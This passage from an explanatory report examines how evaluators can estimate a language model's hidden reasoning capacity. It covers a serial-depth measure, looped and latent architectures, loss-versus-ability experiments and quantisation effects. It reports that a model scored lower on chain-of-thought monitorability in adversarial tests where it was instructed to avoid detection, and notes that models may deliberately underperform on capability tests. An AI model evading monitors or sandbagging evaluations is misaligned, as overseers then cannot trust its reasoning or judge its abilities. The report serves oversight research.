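They add that training must not have passed error signals back through the tokens, because that could turn the tokens into something the next layer can use but a reader can't understand. They call the resulting measure *NLS depth*, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

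These conditions concern how developers built the model, so a chain of thought can meet them all and still be unreadable, even if it becomes garbled during ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, though it is odd in a measure meant to help overseers, because nobody can predict before training how legible a model's reasoning will be. But anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer will run the model can work out its NLS depth in advance.

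COCONUT-style latent reasoning fails the conditions because the model passes on numbers instead of tokens. "Abstract" chain of thought also fails them, because the model reasons in newly added tokens that training never ties to human language. A model may also store numerical memories and read them back in later sessions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the number of layers, the width and the text length then put no limit on depth, because each memory can build on earlier ones.

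Whether depth adds up across a text-diffusion model's steps depends on what the model passes between them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the tokens from each step as readable, so a process with many steps has the depth of one step. Redwood Research, the safety organisation where Sheffield and colleagues did the work, accepts this for LLaDA and Dream in a longer account of NLS depth from September 2026, because those models pass only tokens from step to step. DiffusionGemma also passes numerical states, so the depths of its steps add up.

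The two measures also count gates differently. For NLS depth, any function of two 32-bit numbers is one gate, and a circuit may have up to $10^{26}$ gates. These rules allow several operations to merge into one. Redwood Research arrives at 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of the 4,490 given above for the same model. Depth figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same counting rules.

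### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the hidden size (how many numbers the model keeps for each token) and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms come from the long sums inside each layer, most of which run over the hidden size, while attention also sums over the text. For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 1,976, very close to the detailed count of 1,954. Some of that agreement is luck, since the formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text and most of Gemma's layers attend to only 512 tokens.

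Take a model with 60 layers, a hidden size of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. As $8{,}192 = 2^{13}$ and $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$,

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

The table shows how this figure changes when the developer runs the same stack in other ways. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight chain-of-thought model has an NLS depth above 17,000, and the last column uses that ceiling for comparison.

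| How the stack runs | NLS depth | Share of the 17,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One pass per token, with any amount of written reasoning | 5,160 | 0.3 |
| The whole pass looped four times per token | 20,640 | 1.2 |
| 48 diffusion steps that pass on only tokens | 5,160 | 0.3 |
| 48 diffusion steps that also pass on numerical states | 247,680 | 15 |
| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 5,160,000 | 304 |

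Making the model bigger in the usual ways has much less effect. Doubling the hidden size adds 240 to the 5,160, and doubling the text length adds 60. Redwood Research finds that depth in open-weight models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. It estimates that depth will double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. At that rate, looping a model four times adds as much depth as about seven years of ordinary growth.

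Still, an evaluator learns little from the word "looped" alone. Sixty layers run twice have about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers run once, and many looped models repeat only some of their layers. Latent reasoning can add much more depth. If a developer let the example model take 1,000 latent steps, a ceiling drawn from older models would not show what it could work out silently, even if the depth estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

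### Possible and learned

Training determines what a model computes, within limits set by its depth. The example model has a depth of 5,160 when its weights are random and it can't do anything useful, and it has the same depth after a year of training.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can express solutions to two kinds of problem for inputs of every length. One is recognising *regular languages*, which includes keeping track of a state that changes with each new symbol. The other is *graph connectivity*, which means deciding from a list of direct links whether some chain of them joins two points. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can express solutions to either kind of problem for inputs of every length.

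The logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand, so modest additions to depth could matter a good deal. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Gains vary in trained models. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that repeating a middle block of layers improved results on basic reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two.

Training can also change silent reasoning while depth stays fixed. Redwood Research describes a method that teaches a model to carry out several steps of its written reasoning within one pass. The method does not change the model's NLS depth, because it adds no layers and leaves the tokens the same. If it works, the model should answer more accurately without written reasoning. Two models with a depth of 5,160 may therefore differ widely in what they can work out silently.

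No one has calibrated depth against tasks either. A gate may be a single addition inside one of the model's many matrix multiplications, and nobody knows how many successive gates a trained model uses to carry a digit, let alone to plan a software repair. The evaluator therefore can't infer a list of abilities from the figure 5,160. A high bound neither shows that the model has an ability nor rules one out. A low bound could in principle rule out a long calculation in one pass, if she knew how many successive steps the task required. Even then, the model might give the right answer from memory or by a shortcut with fewer steps.

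Some of the depth is plainly irrelevant to reasoning. Redwood Research names DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 61 layers, as a case its definition gets wrong. In each layer the model rescales a small table of numbers twice, by a procedure that repeats many times, and each rescaling adds 100 to the depth. That makes

$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$$

Each rescaling takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't do any planning. When Redwood Research leaves these operations out, the longest path is 25% shorter. The 17,000 ceiling covers this model too, so it probably overstates how much useful reasoning open-weight models can do in one pass.

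Kimi-K3 is a less clear case because, as well as ordinary attention, it uses layers that update a running numerical state from token to token. Developers usually run these layers one token at a time, which looks like unlimited silent recurrence. But much of an equivalent calculation can run in parallel, so NLS depth rises only moderately. Redwood Research considers the increase somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if the developer had reached the same depth by stacking more layers. It suggests that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of arithmetic along it, which would shrink DeepSeek's excess to almost nothing.

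Both errors are small compared with the factor of 1,000 for latent reasoning, which is the main argument for using the measure. The measure works well for separating very different designs but poorly for similar ones. An evaluator who finds that one transformer has a depth of 5,000 and another 6,000 has learned almost nothing about which reasons better.

For these reasons Sheffield and colleagues want developers to also measure what models can do without written reasoning. Such tests come closer to what overseers care about, but a model may fail them because it didn't seriously attempt the problem or because it deliberately underperformed. Fine-tuning the model to prevent this may add skills as well as uncover existing ones. Evaluators also can't run the tests until the model exists, after the developer has paid to train it.

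### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's *monitorability*, meaning how well an overseer can judge a model's conduct from its chain of thought, is lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial" decrease "across most output token lengths". OpenAI says its findings come largely from adversarial evaluations, in which it instructs the model to avoid detection. The findings therefore show much more about what Astra can do under pressure than about how it behaves in ordinary use.

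Greater depth would be a natural explanation for the drop, since a model that can do more in one pass needs to write less down. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with architectural changes that increased depth and contributed significantly to the drop. Some press reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, treats claims about its architecture as rumour. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data filtering and reinforcement learning but not the network's design.

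The only public figure comes from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the computation graph depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, Astra is far from the bottom row of the table, but it could still be noticeably deeper than its immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that those predecessors were no deeper than GPT-4 and perhaps somewhat shallower, in which case Astra might have two or three times their depth.

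Outsiders can't do much more with the figure, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture and the ratio is therefore relative to an unknown number. The statement also doesn't specify whether the depth is for one token or a whole answer, which differ greatly in any model that carries numerical states from token to token. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's, using the same counting rules for both. Saying that Astra had, for example, three times the depth of Gemma 3 27B would reveal little about Astra's design but still give evaluators a usable number.

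Even an exact figure would not explain the drop in monitorability. As Raschka points out, reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning, and a developer could get the same effect by making an ordinary model larger. OpenAI also finds that Astra has more control over its own chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, which could result from training. NLS depth excludes ordinary post-training by design, so it can't reflect such a change. Separating these causes would require models that differ in depth but share training data and recipe, and Astra and its predecessor don't meet those conditions.

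## Controlled training experiments: does equal loss mean equal ability?

Researchers can train models (usually only small ones) that differ in just one respect and compare them at the same pretraining loss. If equal loss meant equal ability whatever the design, the evaluator could estimate her eleventh model's abilities from its loss, using a curve fitted to the other ten. If the relation fails for some designs, she needs to know which designs and for which abilities.

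### Three routes to the same loss

To get models with practically identical losses, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from known rules, such as a random grammar. From these rules they calculated the lowest loss any model could reach (3.196 for the grammar), then trained several models to about that level. The models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one. To test what a model had learned, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal numbers. One probe task was to identify a hidden grammatical category in the sentence.

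The experiments changed accuracy on the tasks in three ways while the loss stayed the same or nearly the same. Training a model further after its loss had stopped falling continued to raise its accuracy. Making the models larger raised accuracy by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three kinds of artificial text, again with no change in loss. Adding a training objective meant to spoil task performance gave a loss of 3.206, against 3.204 for a normally trained model of the same size and architecture, but lowered the score from 89.9% to 83.1% on one task and from 49.2% to 42.3% on another.

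The most extreme case was a lookup table of the correct probabilities, which had the best possible loss, 3.196, but scored only 71.2% and 39.7%. Like the stored multiplication table in the discussion of mechanisms, it gave the right outputs but had none of the structure that would have helped with a new task.

A toy language of brackets shows how this can happen. Every sentence has as many left brackets as right ones, and the model has to restore one that is missing. A network can solve this by counting each kind of bracket and adding the kind that is one short. It can also combine a large number of random features whose sum gives the right answer for every balanced sentence. Both networks have zero loss, but if the new task is to measure the imbalance in unbalanced strings, the counts are already useful and the random features are irrelevant.

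Liu and colleagues prove that the counting solution is the *flatter* one: small changes to its weights raise the loss less. They also prove that, under some assumptions about the set of best solutions, ordinary training drifts towards flat solutions once the loss has stopped falling. Consistent with this, the measured curvature of the loss was more than twice as high around the deliberately spoiled model as around the normal one.

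These experiments show that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, even within one architecture, but they give little evidence of how often the difference matters in practice. The effect was clearest when models were close to the lowest possible loss, and Liu and colleagues note that nobody can currently train a model to get that close on real text. A probe measures what a classifier can extract from a model's internal numbers, which may be more than the model itself uses.

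### Llama and Mamba on one curve

The best evidence that loss still predicts ability when the architecture changes comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared Llama, a family of transformers, with Mamba, a *state-space model*. Mamba keeps a running numerical summary of fixed size and updates it with each new token, whereas a transformer attends to every earlier token. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained versions of both with about 420 million parameters and added released models from the Llama, Mamba and GPT families. This gave them over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

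For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text, $L_x$, and the loss on a test, $L_y$. They found that the two follow a *shifted power law*:

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

$E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given data could reach on the text and on the test, respectively. $K$ sets the steepness of the curve and $\kappa$ sets its bend. With invented values of $E_x = 2$, $E_y = 2.5$, $K = 1.5$ and $\kappa = 0.8$, a model with a text loss of 3 has a test loss of 4. If it is trained further, to a text loss of 2.5, its test loss falls to about 3.36.

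Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, retrained, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could take in, or the training algorithm's settings made almost no difference. Replacing the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or swapping Llama for Mamba usually had only a small effect, but changing the training text moved the whole curve.

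Their comparison of matched pairs shows how large these effects are. After about 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, Llama and Mamba both had a loss of 2.90 on that text. Their average test losses were 4.04 and 3.88, respectively. When trained on The Pile, a mixture of books, code, papers and web pages, both reached a loss of 2.75 on that text, with average test losses of 4.68 and 4.70. In these two pairs, changing the architecture shifted the test loss by at most 0.16, while changing the training text shifted it by 0.6 to 0.8. The models trained on The Pile did worse on the tests even though their average loss across five collections of general text was lower.

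Results on single tests vary more than the averages do. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 5.27 and its Llama counterpart 5.73. This 0.46 gap means Mamba gave the correct answers about 1.6 times the probability that Llama did. When both models were trained on a third corpus, C4, Llama was slightly ahead. Neither architecture is consistently better, but an estimate for one test could be noticeably off even when the average is right.

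The choice of outcome also limits what the evaluator can conclude. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, not how often a model chose it. This makes the curves smooth and extends them to tests on which small models only guess. Mamba never beat chance on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, yet its losses there followed the power law as well as anywhere else. A shared curve in that region shows that two architectures' losses on correct answers fall at the same rate, but not that the architectures will start solving the problems at the same point.

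One group of released transformers did deviate from the curve. These models use the same weights to read tokens in at the first layer and to predict them at the last. This practice, called weight tying, is unrelated to looping. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that it could explain the deviation but did not test this. They also acknowledge earlier work in which gradually duplicating a model's layers during training markedly changed the relation between loss and accuracy. They still conclude that it is "hard to argue that other architectures would meaningfully alter" the curves. They tested the dominant designs of the time, but the models they retrained and compared included neither looped transformers nor mixture-of-experts models.

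### Twelve layers run twice

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) tested looping. Looping adds opaque serial depth without adding weights, so researchers can separate the effect of depth from that of size.

They began with artificial problems. A one-layer transformer trained to add 32 three-digit numbers got almost none of the sums right. When it ran the same layer twelve times, it got 99.6% right, close to the 100% scored by a model with twelve separate layers and twelve times the parameters.

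They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens from The Pile. The baseline had 24 layers and a billion parameters, and the looped models had fewer layers but repeated them to reach the same depth. In the table, "closed-book questions" test recall of facts, and "reasoning primitives" are tiny exercises in following a chain, such as finding $d$ given $a=1$, $b=2$, $c=a$, $d=b$. Scores are percentages.

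| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Closed-book questions | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 layers run three times | 8.19 | 8.5 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 6 layers run four times | 8.42 | 8.2 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4 layers run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 separate layers, trained to resemble 4 run six times | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

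A looped model that runs twelve layers twice beat the baseline on maths word problems by 34.3 to 29.3, despite having half the parameters and a worse perplexity. This is the most quoted result, but it is also the highest maths score among the looped models, and the others in the table scored between 24.8 and 29.8. Results on the reasoning primitives were more consistent. Every looped model beat the baseline on them, including one with a sixth of the baseline's parameters.

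These models don't have equal losses, so Saunshi and colleagues also plotted each model's accuracy against its perplexity every 20,000 training steps. Looped and ordinary models fell on nearly the same line for closed-book questions, but the looped models did better at the same perplexity on maths problems and on questions about a supplied passage. The gap was wider still on the reasoning primitives. An evaluator who used her old curve would therefore estimate a looped model's memory for facts roughly correctly but underestimate its reasoning.

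The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against the proxy. That model has 24 separate layers, like the baseline, instead of a looped block. Saunshi and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next, until their similarity was about 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The model's architecture, training text and perplexity are practically the same as the baseline's, but its maths score is 7 points higher. With other block sizes or a weaker penalty, the maths gain was between 1.7 and 3.5 points, and under the weaker penalty the score on reasoning primitives fell from 47.5 to 42.5. The size of the benefit depends on details that nobody has explained yet, but all five versions improved on the baseline in maths.

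### Experts and factual recall

Mixture-of-experts models add weights without adding depth, so they are a natural counterpart to looped models. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense transformers, which use all their weights on every token.

Jelassi and colleagues start with a theorem about a simple graph problem, which is to decide from a list of friendships whether two particular people have a friend in common. They prove that a single-layer transformer below a certain width, or hidden size, cannot solve this problem in general, however many experts it has. A dense model that is only somewhat wider can solve it. The width matters because attention has to combine information about both people's friends before the experts process it. If the model is too narrow, some of that information never reaches the experts, and they cannot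 recover it.

Adding experts uses parameters that could have made the model wider. At the same total number of parameters, a model with 64 experts is about an eighth as wide as a dense one, because each expert's parameter count grows with the square of the width. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that with enough experts, the narrower model must fail on a problem that its dense equivalent can solve. Their theorem covers one layer, and real models have dozens, so it explains a tendency but doesn't set a limit for any released system.

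Training experiments showed the same tendency. When models had to memorise an invented phone book, the amount they could memorise rose with their total number of parameters, including those in experts that a given token never used. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters memorised more than a dense model with ten times as many. But adding experts did little to improve how well models found the shortest path through a graph of 50 points.

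Jelassi and colleagues then trained 20-layer models on about 63 billion tokens of ordinary text or of mathematics. At equal total parameters, mixture-of-experts models matched dense ones on questions of fact and did worse on commonsense and maths. At equal perplexity, they were better at recalling facts and about equal at reasoning, which the common summary "experts are bad at reasoning" leaves out. An evaluator who predicted ability from perplexity using a curve fitted to dense models would therefore get a mixture-of-experts model's reasoning roughly right and underestimate its knowledge. The training text included questions from the tests' own training sets, which may have helped whichever design memorises best.

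### State-space models on isolated skills

Allen-Zhu (2025) argues in *Physics of Language Models* that pretraining loss is an unreliable proxy for intelligence because ordinary text mixes many skills, and a model can lower its loss by getting better at the easy ones. He says that state-space models like Mamba often reach a low perplexity early in training because they memorise quickly, but do badly on complex reasoning.

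His alternative is to train models on artificial tasks that each need one skill. In the task for reasoning depth, the model reads a shuffled list of which item follows which, and must name the item a set number of places after a given one, such as eight, without writing out the steps. Another task measures how many facts about invented people a model can store per parameter.

Mamba2 did well at storing facts and poorly at reasoning. To make the comparison fairer, Allen-Zhu gave every architecture the same small addition, a "Canon layer", which mixes each token's representation with those of nearby tokens. Linear models such as Mamba2 could then store about 40% more knowledge than transformers, but transformers could follow chains of reasoning two to four times as long. He traces linear models' weaker reasoning to small errors that build up as they repeatedly compress text into a running state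 and retrieve from it. Lack of memory isn't the cause, since the state has far more room than the tasks need.

These tests control the training task and the design, so they don't directly answer whether models with equal loss on ordinary text are equally able. Artificial tasks may also exaggerate differences that hardly matter in use. But experiments on ordinary text might miss such differences, according to Allen-Zhu. He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and all of them failed the simplest two-step problems. The models read three people's birth years, then three statements that each named another person born in the same year as one of the first three. They could only guess the second group's birth years. He also found that changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%.

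### Whether the results conflict

Put side by side, the experiments differ in almost everything except the question.

| Study | Designs compared | Scale | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Transformers and Mamba | Mostly about 400 million parameters, up to about 8 billion tokens | Loss on the correct answer | Nearly equal at equal loss |
| Saunshi and colleagues | Looped and ordinary transformers | Up to 1 billion parameters, 250 billion tokens | Accuracy by type of task | At equal loss, equal recall and better reasoning when looped |
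| Jelassi and colleagues | Mixture-of-experts and dense transformers | 20 layers, about 63 billion tokens | Accuracy by type of task | At equal loss, better recall with experts and about equal reasoning |
| Allen-Zhu | Transformers and linear models | Small models on artificial tasks | Success at one skill at a time | Linear models store more and reason less deeply; loss not matched |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of designs. Llama and Mamba process text differently, but both pass each token once through a stack in which every layer has its own weights. Looping raises the ratio of depth to stored weights, and adding experts lowers it. Looping improves reasoning beyond what the loss predicts, while recall stays roughly in line with the loss. Adding experts improves recall beyond what the loss predicts, while reasoning stays roughly in line. Loss is an average over tokens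 that require recall and tokens that require reasoning, so two designs can reach the same loss with different mixtures of recall and reasoning ability.

Whether architecture appears to matter also depends on the tests used. The nine tests behind the Llama and Mamba curves are multiple-choice sets about commonsense, science and general knowledge. None resembles the maths problems or the chains of assignments on which looped models did best. If Saunshi and colleagues had tested only closed-book questions, they would also have reported that architecture makes no difference.

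The remaining disagreement is about problems with several steps. If Allen-Zhu is right, a transformer and a Mamba model with equal loss on ordinary text should perform differently on these problems once both are large enough to attempt them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect them to perform similarly, but they tested at a scale where models can hardly reason at all. Allen-Zhu reports that early results from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, agree with his smaller experiments. That makes his view somewhat more likely, though the decisive experiment would take large models of both kinds with equal loss and test them on such problems.

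Studies also disagree about whether the shape of an ordinary transformer matters at equal loss. Liu and colleagues cite work by Tay and others in which a deep, narrow transformer did better than a shallow, wide one with the same loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied depth and width and saw no change in their curves. Here too the studies measured different outcomes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' main comparison for model size was between losses on different texts, which could easily miss a difference in reasoning.

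### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

Developers use loss to predict how well a model they have not built yet will perform, as well as to compare finished models. They train a few small models, plot their test results against loss, and extend the curve. For this to work, the curve must have a simple shape and be the same across different designs.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the shape is simple. The usual formula is

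$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ is the loss on a chosen text, $y$ the result on the task, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The relation between $y$ and $e^{cx}$ is then a straight line, which is why researchers call it a linear law. Lourie and colleagues went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and others and found a good fit for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, results got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

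They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus looked better than models trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4. The order flipped when loss was measured on computer code.

The 39% figure applies to one collection of tasks and small models, and some of the failures may come from the set-up. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first group of models, which covered a wider range of losses, but not in the second, only because the losses there were too close together. CommonsenseQA had an erratic curve in the first group and a clean one in the second. An evaluator who finds a straight line in one group of models therefore still has to check for it in the next.

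Equal loss can mean equal ability even when ability changes irregularly as loss falls. Two models could improve suddenly on the same task at the same loss, so that either model's results could be used to predict the other's, even though nobody could have predicted the jump itself. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), relies on this distinction. It assumes that ability depends only on loss when training data is held fixed, and it recommends that researchers compare designs by how efficiently they reach a given loss.

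The paper makes a good case that such comparisons need careful tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The expected relation between size and loss didn't appear when 4 settings were tried at each size. It was visible but imprecise with 64, and an accurate fit took 256. A new design that looks worse than an old one in a small experiment may only have been tuned less.

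The paper tests its central assumption on one architectural change, comparing transformers that rescale their numbers before each main step with ones that rescale them after. Accuracy on several simple tasks, including ARC-Easy, followed the same trend for both versions. The change is mild, and the models had at most 134 million parameters. The result is consistent with the Llama and Mamba curves.

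A developer who followed the recommendation and chose by loss would have rejected the looped model with twelve layers run twice, because its perplexity was 7.90 against 7.40, and would not have learned that it was better at maths. Saunshi and colleagues say that poor perplexity is the main reason language-model researchers had ignored looping. The model with the similarity penalty is even harder to reconcile with the assumption that ability depends on loss alone, because it had the same data, architecture and loss as its baseline yet differed in ability. The assumption is a reasonable working rule for small adjustments to a standard transformer, but it is false as a general law.

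Even where the rule holds, it may not help an outside evaluator. Both *Small-Scale Experiments* and Mayilvahanan and colleagues find or accept that changing the training data breaks the relation. The evaluator's eleven models come from different developers, who train on different text and seldom publish it.

### Proxies meant to replace loss

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, propose a measure that keeps most of the cheapness of loss and is closer to the task. They take an expert's written solution to a problem and run it through the model, which writes nothing itself. At each token they record how well the model anticipated the expert. If a geometry proof continues with "isosceles", for instance, they might check whether that was among the five tokens the model thought most likely. They then average over the solution:

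$$\Phi = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the measurement at token $t$, and $w_t$ is a weight that can give more influence to rare tokens or to tokens where the model is uncertain. Combining ten measurements with eight weightings gives 80 possible proxies. The hope is that these proxies might show, step by step, how close a model is to solving a problem it is still too weak to solve.

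In their hardest test, they ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult benchmarks in maths, science and programming. They fitted a combination of the 80 proxies on four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on two others. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. Ranking by loss on general web text gave 0.36, and the best single proxy gave 0.54. The 0.81 may be too high for a set of entirely new models, because each fit used a random 60% of the models and Patel and colleagues then measured the ranking over all 18.

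The 0.36 for loss doesn't contradict the Llama and Mamba result, because the 18 models had different training data and different further training, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues would expect loss to fail under those conditions. But it does show how little an evaluator can learn from loss about a mixed group of released models.

Patel and colleagues also used the proxies to choose training data and to forecast accuracy at the end of a training run. Computed on models with only 4 million parameters, their best proxy correctly ordered more than 85% of pairs among 25 training corpora, judged by the accuracy of models with a billion parameters. Getting the same quality from ordinary test scores took about 10,000 times as much compute. They also used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. The average error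 over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points with the new proxies, 5.9 with loss and 5.5 with training compute. But the new proxies had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, and on ARC-Easy their error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for loss.

These proxies improve on loss mainly because they are closer to the task. They still need calibration because no single proxy worked best everywhere, so researchers have to choose and weight them using models whose benchmark scores are already known. All the forecasts over training come from one model family at one size, and Patel and colleagues leave open whether the method works for mixture-of-experts models. A new design could also distort these proxies in a way that it wouldn't distort loss. The method gives a higher score to a model that assigns high probability to the steps an expert would write down, and a model that does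 much of its reasoning without writing it out, or reaches answers by another route, may assign high probability to quite different text.

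## Experiments on altered models: compression, distillation and unlearning

Developers often alter a model after training it but keep quoting the original's scores. For example, a company may publish benchmark results for a full model and then serve a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. If the evaluator's eleventh model is a compressed copy of the tenth, she has good reason to expect similar abilities, because the copy retains almost everything from the original. She can also check by comparing the two, since the original is still available.

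### Storing weights with fewer bits

*Quantisation* compresses a model by storing its numbers, usually the weights, less precisely. Weights typically start at 16 bits each and are often reduced to four, which allow only 16 different values. If a small group of weights runs from 0 to 1.5, four bits give values 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Two bits give only 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the same weight becomes 0.5. Quantisation leaves the architecture unchanged but slightly alters almost every weight.

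*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attention weights that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to are more sensitive to quantisation than those that determine what information it passes on. It also finds that behaviour usually shifts even when accuracy and perplexity, the two standard checks on a quantised model, remain stable.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that accuracy can hold steady while behaviour changes. They quantised chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families in six ways and compared each copy with its original, question by question. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers *flipped* from right to wrong or wrong to right.

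Rounding errors correct about as many answers as they spoil because models tend to have lower confidence in their wrong answers. On MMLU questions, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it answered correctly and 0.43 when it answered wrongly, so a small disturbance was more likely to change a wrong answer. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

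With four options, a wrong answer that changes has about a one-in-three chance of becoming right. At these rates, a model with 470 right answers out of 1,000 would lose about 23 and gain about as many. A more accurate model keeps the same score only if its changed wrong answers become right more often than that one-in-three chance. Dutta and colleagues say they usually do, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

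Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4, and a quantised copy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, both have a perplexity of 2.5 over those tokens, though the copy will write quite different text.

### Whether flips matter

Flips may not matter to someone who only needs the total score. To test whether they signal wider damage, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 mark the models' replies to 80 two-part questions from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. Llama 2 70B scored 7.4 out of 10 at 16 bits and between 6.8 and 7.2 when quantised. In one reply, the 4-bit copy included books from 1954 in a list that was supposed to contain only books published after 1980. But the smaller Llama models sometimes scored higher after quantisation, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's marking. The evidence of damage therefore comes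 mainly from the larger models and from selected bad replies.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) object in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that flips don't show that a model has got worse. When they ran the same Llama 3.1 8B model twice, 1.3% of its results flipped. Moving it to other hardware or software flipped up to 2.8%. This can happen because computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

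They recommend a test that uses only the questions that either the original or the copy, but not both, gets right. If the copy is as good as the original, it should be right on about half of them. On 25,282 questions, their figures imply that a 4-bit copy lost about 1,815 that the original got right and gained about 1,380. A gap that size is almost never due to chance, yet accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, which would count as negligible under a 2% rule. An 8-bit copy flipped 8.7% of results, roughly 1,100 in each direction, with no loss of accuracy.

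So accuracy is more informative than Dutta and colleagues suggest, provided that the evaluator compares individual answers. But the 8-bit copy flipped three times as many results as any rerun of the original. It has changed, even if it hasn't got worse on these tests, and it could be worse at a task they don't cover.

A sharp fall in a score does not always mean a loss of ability. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the program that ran the copy, because the drop was much smaller when they used a different program.

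Researchers can also compare the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to tokens before picking an answer. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much probability would have to move between tokens to turn the copy's prediction into the original's. For one 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B, 56% of the probability would have to move, although accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%.

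Despite this striking contrast, the measure is a poor guide to lost ability. With the same 4-bit method, only 3% of Mistral 7B's probability moved, and its accuracy on the same test fell by 1.9 points. The mismatch may arise partly because the measure covers only the first token after the prompt, whereas accuracy depends on the whole answer. Qamar and colleagues claim only that the measure shows faithfulness to the original. They also found that a score can stay stable because a model gives the same answer to every question, as their two smallest models did on a yes-or-no test, scoring 62.2% at every level of precision.

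### Quantised reasoning models

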